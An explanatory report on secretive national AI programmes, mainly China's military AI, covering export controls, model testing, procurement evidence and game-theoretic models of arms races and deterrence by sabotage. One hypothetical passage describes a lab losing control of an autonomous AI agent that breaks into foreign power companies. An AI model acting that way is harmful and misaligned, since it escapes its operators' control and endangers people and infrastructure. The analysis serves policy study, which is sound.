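# Non-transparent national AI programmes and how Western governments respond to them

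## What makes a national AI programme non-transparent

A national AI programme is everything a state does, directly or through companies and universities, to develop and use artificial intelligence. It is non-transparent to the extent that outsiders cannot observe or check what its systems can do, where the state uses them, what safeguards it applies and what accidents it has had. Every country with a modern army keeps some of this information secret. Western governments worry mainly about China. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the American bank JPMorganChase, treats AI competition as a race between two countries. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made AI central to their plans for future war. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also secretive, but their programmes are smaller.

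A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run a model, which engineers measure in operations. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone can download and run it. Published weights are called open weights, but the training data usually stay private. Governments try to control where chips and models go through export controls, rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or users. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for artificial intelligence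 in general, so an American rule about "SI chips" is a rule about AI chips.

### Five things a state can hide

A state can hide five things about its AI programme: what its systems can do; what it uses them for; how it tests them and who has the authority to stop them; who funds the work and owns the companies doing it; and its accidents, faults and cancelled projects. Capabilities and uses are separate because a military headquarters may be running a publicly tested model without outsiders knowing.

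Capability, military use, ownership and accidents each require different evidence. A laboratory can measure the capability of a model it has downloaded, but the result doesn't show who in the military uses it. A company register may list a company's owner, but it doesn't record accidents.

In China the five are hard to separate, because the state deliberately ties civilian research to the army through military-civil fusion, a policy that moves technology, people and money between the two. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and under Xi Jinping its main aim has become letting the army draw on the civilian economy. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later made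 himself head of the commission that carries it out, according to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). In AI the policy works through fairly ordinary channels: conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. It is uncertain how much of the PLA's progress the policy explains. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou could not tell whether it had caused the trends they found, and note that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, for reasons that are unclear.

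The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its adoption of AI "intelligentisation". In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Stokes (2024) describes it as the last of three stages. Mechanisation means fielding modern equipment, informatisation means linking that equipment through networks, and intelligentisation means building AI, big data and other new technologies into the whole force. The PLA intends the stages to overlap. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027, and Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes 2035 as the next milestone for modernising the armed forces. The aim is public, but the US Department of War judged that throughout 2024 the PLA was still working out the theory behind it and experimenting with different uses.

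Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Chinese officials say the law does not require companies to break other countries' laws, and foreign lawyers disagree about how far a firm could refuse a request. The duty of secrecy may matter more for transparency than the duty to assist. A company that had helped the intelligence services could not lawfully admit it, so a company's denial is weak evidence of whether it helped.

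The table applies the five kinds to China.

| What a state can hide | What outsiders can see in China | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Commercial models that anyone can test; weapons at air shows with advertised AI features | How well military systems work in the field |
| Use | PLA writings on intelligentised warfare; some public contract notices | Which units rely on which models, and for which decisions |
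| Testing and control | Rules for civilian AI services; some companies' own test results | Military test standards; how much a human decides before a weapon fires |
| Money and ownership | The announced defence budget; company registrations | Military research spending; the real owners of some suppliers |
| Failures | Occasional announcements about dismissed officers | Accidents and faults in military AI |

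Outsiders can at least roughly estimate how much military spending China leaves out of its announced budget. China announced a defence budget of about $231 billion for 2024. The US Department of War estimates that it probably spent between $304 billion and $377 billion, or 32 to 63 percent more. This is a rival's estimate, but the department says outside experts broadly agree that the official figure is incomplete. China does not announce what it spends on military research or procurement, so nobody can work out from the published budget what share goes to AI.

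The ownership of suppliers is less clear. McFaul and his co-authors collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Close to three-quarters of these were firms that reported no state ownership. This classification relies on the companies' own descriptions, and the researchers warn that many of the firms almost certainly have indirect or concealed ties to the state, so the figure may not show that the PLA now buys from a lively private sector. The data also exclude classified contracts, so the most sensitive suppliers may be missing.

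The best evidence of how China handles failures comes from outside AI. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, vanished from public view in August 2023, and when officials were asked about him more than two weeks later, they said they were unaware of the situation. The Department of War regards the announcement of another senior officer's suspension, in November 2024, as a rare case of candour. It also links corruption in procurement to faulty lids on missile silos, and reports that in March 2024 a vice-chairman of China's top military body complained that false reports were reaching the leadership. If subordinates hide faults in missile silos from their commanders, they may well hide faults in software too, and Beijing would then be unable to disclose its AI accidents fully even if it wanted to.

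### Open in one respect, closed in another

Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. In one sense, this makes them more open about capability than the leading American companies, whose strongest models outsiders can usually use only through the developer's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses widely use such models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far. Yet Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. Published weights let an American agency measure in detail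 what Zhipu's model does, but they contain no record of who in the Chinese state uses it.

The models' funding is only partly visible. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The committees were arguing for American countermeasures, which may have influenced how they described Beijing's intentions, but NIST's finding does not depend on their argument.

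Even on capability, open weights reveal less than the term suggests. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, so testers ask it questions and learn only about the situations they thought to try. The House committees argue that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is possible, and ordinary evaluations could miss such differences in any developer's model.

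The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025 shows that some facts about a programme are easier for outsiders to learn than others. In its study, JPMorganChase describes the release as the moment when outsiders discovered that the gap between American and Chinese AI was much narrower than many had thought. It argues that neither government, nor the companies under it, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. But DeepSeek had already published some of its methods. The Department of War mentions a scientific paper from mid-2024 in which the company's researchers described more efficient ways of using their chips, so part of the surprise was probably due to inattention abroad. The number of chips was harder to learn. The department puts the stockpile held by DeepSeek and its parent at roughly 50,000 advanced processors from the American chipmaker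 Nvidia.

American openness has a different shape. As DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) recounts, the Pentagon publicly announced that its staff would get commercial models from Google and from Elon Musk's company xAI through a shared platform. The weights of those products are closed, but the fact that the military uses them is not a secret. (What American forces do with AI in classified work is another question.)

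### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles or warships

A Department of War report estimates that China's stock of nuclear warheads is in the low 600s, and the department believes that the PLA has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Warheads and silos are physical objects that can be counted and located. The way physical objects move can also reveal their purpose. China describes one of its satellites as a test of communications technology, but the department doubts this because the satellite has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft. The report gives no comparable count for military AI. It lists the fields in which China is investing, including drones, intelligence analysis, support for decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

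The simplest reason a national AI programme is non-transparent is that AI is software. A satellite image of a data centre does not show which programs are running inside, and an army can copy a model to another site or replace it overnight without moving anything a camera would notice. Stokes uses drones as an example. Knowing that an aircraft has no crew tells an observer very little about its autonomy, because a drone steered by a person over radio can look the same from the ground as one whose software chooses its targets. Systems that sort intelligence or advise commanders are even harder to observe, since they need no distinctive hardware.

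AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and military uses. A language model that writes code for a bank can also help to write code for a cyberattack, and one that answers customers' questions can also answer questions from a military staff officer. A military can also use models developed in another country. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, a Reuters report, describes Chinese researchers using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. If the report is right, part of a closed military programme used products that American companies sell to the public.

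Chips are the best means governments have found of tracking a national AI programme, because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies, but they are still hard to use for this purpose. The same processor can train a chatbot or a target-recognition system. Buyers can also hide their identity. The Department of War reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Even a complete count of the processors in China would miss chips that Chinese companies use elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, explains that these companies could get around the ban on shipments by using restricted chips in other countries over the internet.

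AI systems are also hard to understand for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Yuan, drawing on Chinese analysts, describes AI as a "black box": neither side in a crisis can reliably work out why the other's system recommends what it does, or predict what it will do next. Often the side that owns the system cannot either. Disclosure would help with the first four kinds of secret and with past accidents, but even a fully candid PLA could not promise foreigners that its software would behave as described in untested conditions.

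### Who does what in Washington and Brussels

No single Western authority deals with all this. The main actors, with the powers that matter here, are these:

- The US Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also keeps the Entity List.
- The US Treasury imposes financial sanctions and restricts some American investment in Chinese AI.
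- The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, assesses the PLA for Congress, talks to it directly and buys AI for American forces.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST and so part of Commerce, evaluates American and foreign models, but it cannot ban one.
- The European Commission proposes EU legislation and enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market.
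- The EU member states grant export licences, screen foreign investments and run their own armies and intelligence services; they must agree unanimously before the EU can impose sanctions.

The American division of labour is looser in practice than on paper. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to AI chips, but said in the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's own security staff, had written it (BIS, 2026). The rule also extends export controls beyond the shipping of goods. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

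The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand technical documentation from a Chinese company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives the Commission no power to ask how any army, Chinese or European, uses AI.

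## How secrecy about AI can lead to arms races, accidents and war

Neither China nor the West can make the other disclose its military AI, so each has to guess what the other has. Bad guesses can push rivals into an arms race, wreck a bargain that would have prevented a war, or turn an accident into a crisis. A hidden failure in one country can also harm people in others. But there is a serious argument that knowing more about a rival can increase the danger, at least in a close race.

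### Planning for the worst case

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms too and neither becomes more secure. This can happen even when neither wants a war. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse, because a government that can't see what its rival has tends to prepare for the most dangerous thing the rival might have.

Suppose that State A's military AI is at level 70 on an arbitrary scale, and its analysts put State B at 50, give or take 30. A's best estimate is that it is 20 ahead, but a cautious defence ministry plans for B being at 80. It therefore assumes that A may be 10 behind, and speeds up. If B really is at 50 and its analysts put A at 70, also give or take 30, B plans for A being at 100, believes it may be 50 behind, and speeds up too. Once A's extra effort has raised it to 85, B's worst case rises to 115. If each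 side's margin of error had been 10 instead of 30, A would have planned for B being at 60 and seen that it was ahead even in the worst case. B would have learned that it was at least 10 behind, so better information would have reassured A more than B.

Wang's *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict* describes a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that China reveals so little about its military AI that a secret breakthrough could surprise the United States.

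*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts the best-known historical case, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up the race. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961, when it had 40 of these missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

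The timing is also evidence that secrecy was not the only cause. Uncertainty may have started the build-up, but the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it had learned the truth.

Qi Haotian raises a related objection in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Qi accepts that each country speeds up because it fears falling behind, and that the two could "win the race but lose security", but thinks their rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both also hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour. If so, openness would remove only the fear of falling behind. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and deny that the United States is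 in a race worth running. If they are right, being 10 points behind does a country little harm, and Washington could reduce the pressure by changing its own assumptions, without learning anything new about China.

The evidence on how often arms races end in war is also mixed, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Early statistical studies found that rapid arming and war tend to go together. A 1987 study found no added risk from short bursts of arming, and a 1997 study found that most arms races make conflict more likely, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals do not. The United States and China arguably fall under both exceptions. For AI, the more immediate danger of worst-case planning may be that hurried developers skip safety work.

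### Bargains that fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two explanations for why they sometimes fail to. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

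In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Both believe A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10), and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

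Now suppose that A has secretly built an AI targeting system that raises its chance of winning to 85 percent. A can expect 75 from a war and refuses anything less. B still believes in the old odds and won't concede more than 70, so they can't reach a deal. If B knew the facts, it would expect only 5 from fighting, and both would gain from a split of, say, 80 to 20. A can't just tell B about the system, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might show B how to jam or deceive the system. AI is especially prone to this problem. A state can parade a missile without making it much less useful, but a software weakness may be useless to an attacker once the defender knows about it.

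But uncertainty doesn't always make war more likely. Malone and Spaniel (2021), in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*, study a state that doesn't know how highly its opponent values the thing in dispute. They find that this uncertainty can narrow the gap between the minimum offers that different types of opponent would accept. The state then needs to concede only slightly more to satisfy every type, and a cautious state does so. The result is less reassuring about hidden weapons, because they affect the outcome of a war rather than what the opponent wants.

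A more serious limit to openness is Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side hides anything. Suppose both states know that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 percent next year, when a new AI system enters service. A will then expect 80 from a war and accept no less, which leaves B with at most 20, whereas B can expect 30 by fighting today. A may promise to take less next year, but B can't enforce that promise. If next year's division will last, B does better to attack now. In this case, openness about A's programme gives B the warning it needs to attack early.

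### Accidents that look like attacks

A war could also start from an event that no government intended. For example, a Chinese laboratory could lose control of an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, and the agent could break into American power companies. American analysts might trace the traffic to a network that the Chinese military also uses. Beijing would truthfully deny an attack, but American officials could not rely on the denial, because Beijing would also deny a real one. The agent's logs might settle the matter, but sharing them would reveal how Chinese systems work. Without the logs, American officials would have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing whether the attack was deliberate. The same could happen with the two countries reversed.

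As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the collection by Xiao and colleagues, considers this danger underappreciated. Xiao adds that major powers already distrust each other so deeply that they could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

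So far this argument rests on plausibility, because Xiao gives no example of a government that mistook an AI failure for an attack. A government that suffers an ambiguous intrusion also has good reasons to investigate before it retaliates. Ambiguity can even help leaders who want to avoid a fight, because they can accept a doubtful explanation without losing face. This objection is weaker when there is little time to investigate. Qi warns that military AI leaves less time for decisions, and that an isolated incident could grow into a confrontation too quickly for commanders to control it.

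General openness about AI would do little to help officials in that position, because a model's published test scores don't show whether an intrusion was deliberate. The officials need a prompt explanation that they have some reason to believe. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for this purpose.

### Safety failures that outsiders never hear of

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. That outbreak stayed local, but the influenza epidemic of 1977 and 1978 spread more widely. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that its virus probably came from a research laboratory too. In both cases people outside the laboratory bore the risk without knowing about it.

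AI failures can cross borders in a similar way, because countries run much of the same software. If a developer discovers that its model can break into a common operating system and keeps quiet, defenders elsewhere don't know what to repair. If a developer hides the failure of a safeguard, other laboratories may repeat the mistake. Anthropic took the opposite course in April 2026. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how the company announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, restricted access to the model, and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws.

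A warning about a dangerous AI capability also reveals to competitors that someone has built a very capable model. Ding, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, analyses this problem with a formal model of two laboratories, one of which finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves. The rival believes the warning, but it also knows that dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so it may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose when a rival speeds up.

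Paying laboratories to publish doesn't solve this, because it produces more warnings and makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. With one set of values that fits Ding's assumptions, advanced laboratories publish 8 percent of their dangerous findings, less advanced ones publish 18 percent, and the rival speeds up after 50 percent of warnings. If the total benefit of publishing increases by half, those figures rise to 12, 27 and 75 percent.

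Disclosure can still reduce risk in the model. If a laboratory publishes warnings only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will do so only when the protection outweighs the added danger from racing, so those warnings lower the overall risk. Adding a confidential channel to defenders also makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. It is harder to see how such a channel would work between governments. A company can warn the makers of an operating system without telling its competitor, but if Washington warns Beijing, the defenders and the competitor may answer to the same government.

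### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) made the best-known argument that information can do harm, in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

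Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is therefore as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model compares three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows the capabilities of all teams.

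With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other team's is 1.2, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees a rival close behind and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent. If the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead, the chance of disaster is still 25 percent with private information, but it falls to zero with public information because the leader sees that its lead is large enough to take every precaution.

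Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but no government can choose it because a state knows at least something about its own programme. The practical choice is between secrecy and openness, shown in the last two columns. Openness adds 9 percentage points of risk between the bitter enemies in the first row, but removes 11 in the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners brings a bigger advantage. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that more information increases the danger, but they point out this exception.

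The information in their model is about capability. The teams cannot inspect or agree on each other's precautions, so the result is not an argument against openness about safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues revisited the question for two states and dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added a measure of "decisiveness", m, for how strongly a lead affects the result. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95 percent. When m is lower, luck matters more and public information is safer, because a state gains too little from cutting corners to overtake a close rival.

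The paper illustrates the two effects with four historical cases. During the missile gap, the United States raced because it believed it was behind. The Soviet Union's public launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own programme and reached orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because everyone knows how far behind they would start. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does not test the model on a full set of technology races.

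Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still unsure what will work, and higher when a new technology improves on an existing one. If more chips and money now reliably produce better models, the race has probably become more decisive since their article appeared. That would strengthen the case for keeping exact capabilities secret.

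A wide gap can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a wider gap increases the risk between highly hostile rivals. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though success would, on average, leave them worse off. Better information about the danger would not stop them, because each already expects the outcome to be bad.

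There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had expected the size of that risk to affect players' choices, but raising its maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those in the lead. These results fit the worry about close and visible races, but the behaviour of paid volunteers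 in a short game is weak evidence of how defence ministries would act.

An arms race can also continue because each side would be slow to detect that the other had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and they note that the firms could represent the United States and China. Past a certain level of danger, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other does too. Both stop if each can see immediately when the other has. But if detection takes too long, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome.

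If the two firms distrust each other, however, modestly faster detection could leave them worse off, though much faster detection would help. Each may fear that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. In one numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. When the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, the two can no longer agree to stop together. One of them finds it worthwhile to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

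### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rival states to see each other's AI programmes so that each can threaten to attack the other's. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance. A threatened state could sabotage the project covertly, then attack it openly through computer networks, and finally bomb its data centres. If each side expects this, neither will try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Very large training projects need great quantities of chips and electricity, so a rival has a reasonable chance of finding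 and attacking them.

MAIM relies on states holding back because their rivals can see what they are doing, so it only works if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard that is. A data centre is easy to find, but a new training method that makes its chips ten times as useful can be invisible from outside. A state could fail to deter a rival because it missed such an advance, or attack a harmless project because it wrongly believed there had been one. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that nobody has defined a clear limit that could be monitored, and that sabotage might not stop a determined programme.

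The threat could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, which would leave only missile strikes. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to the proposal because threatening to sabotage a rival is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is a form of self-defence. Their reply answers the moral objection but doesn't make hidden progress easier to see. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurances, and defences that would let a country withstand a rival's advance.

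### When transparency lowers the risk

The effect of transparency depends first on what a state reveals. Information about accidents, safeguards and limits on military use helps a rival interpret events and protect itself, and it gives away less about who is ahead than exact capabilities do. Revealing exact capabilities is most likely to help when one state is far ahead and hostility is limited, or when a small lead doesn't decide the race. It is most likely to do harm when two bitter rivals are almost level and each believes the winner will take everything. Many people in Washington and Beijing describe their race in roughly those terms, so publishing precise military capabilities could make both governments hurry.

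The information also has to be believable and arrive in time. Khrushchev's boast was public, but it left the United States less well informed. A rival will discount any statement that a bluffing government could make just as easily, so disclosure reassures it only if it can check the claim. An inspection thorough enough for that may expose secrets the state wants to protect. Even truthful and timely information can't remove the commitment problem. A state with proof that its rival will gain an advantage has a reason to strike first unless it gets some assurance about how the rival will use that advantage.

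## How outsiders estimate what a closed programme can do

Because a rival's own statements prove little, governments and researchers look for other evidence of what China's AI can do. They read what the PLA asks companies to build, test the models that Chinese companies release, estimate how many chips those companies have, and use secret intelligence. All of these methods can mislead, and none shows directly how well a PLA unit can fight with AI.

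### Procurement notices, patents and journals

Most of the open research on the PLA's AI purchases comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. PLA units advertise many of their smaller projects publicly, partly to attract companies that have never worked for the military. In an early study, CSET researchers analysed 343 contracts for AI equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020.

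The 2,857 PLA contract awards that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024 were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The PLA was probably buying more, although it may also have published a larger share of its contracts.

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul gathered more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset themselves. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, produce deepfakes, or predict social unrest from news and social media. Many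 requests were for decision-support systems, which sort information and recommend actions to commanders. The PLA hopes these will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments and prototypes.

Procurement notices show only what a unit wanted and whether a company agreed to supply it. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons, so they probably missed the most advanced work. They may also have counted too much, because their definition of AI-related goods includes virtual reality and data management. Other analysts can't easily check their reading, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers cite none of them individually, given the sensitivity of the material. They do invite questions about their sources.

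Patents have a similar weakness. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study (Remler 2026), mentions that Beihang University, an important PLA research partner, has filed patents for using DeepSeek's models to help drone swarms deal with small, slow, low-flying threats. The patents show that engineers have thought of this use, but not that any unit has adopted it.

Chinese military journals can be frank about problems with military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language articles published between 2020 and 2022, and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the arms industry wrote another 16. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about insecure networks, communications in heavy fighting, poor data, inadequate sensors and weak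 testing standards. Some also feared that unreliable AI could escalate a war or fire on China's own troops.

These authors may not know about secret projects, and censors may have removed the most candid articles. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that China lacked it. This inference is reasonable, but it could make the PLA look weaker than it is, because engineers who want funding also have a reason to describe a gap. The articles also predate the Chinese language models that the PLA now uses.

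Bresnick's articles in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* show how much the choice of evidence matters. *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) stressed the difficulties. *China's AI Arsenal* (March 2026), written with Probasco and McFaul, described the PLA's rapid push to adopt AI. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the three analysed thousands of procurement requests and concluded that the PLA was testing AI for crewless combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA may well have made progress between the two articles. But procurement requests describe what an army hopes to acquire, while journal articles discuss its problems, so some of the change in tone probably comes from the difference in sources. Both articles could be right, because an army can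 experiment widely with systems that don't yet work reliably.

### Testing the models that companies release

Testing gives firmer results, at least for models with open weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloads these models and runs them on its own servers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, NIST said when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was also behind the best American models.

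In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used item response theory, a method psychologists developed to compare students who sit several exams, to combine the scores. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts capability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

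DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI put the gap at about eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen in training.

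CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June. These are some of the scores from that assessment:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
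| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 39% | 71% |

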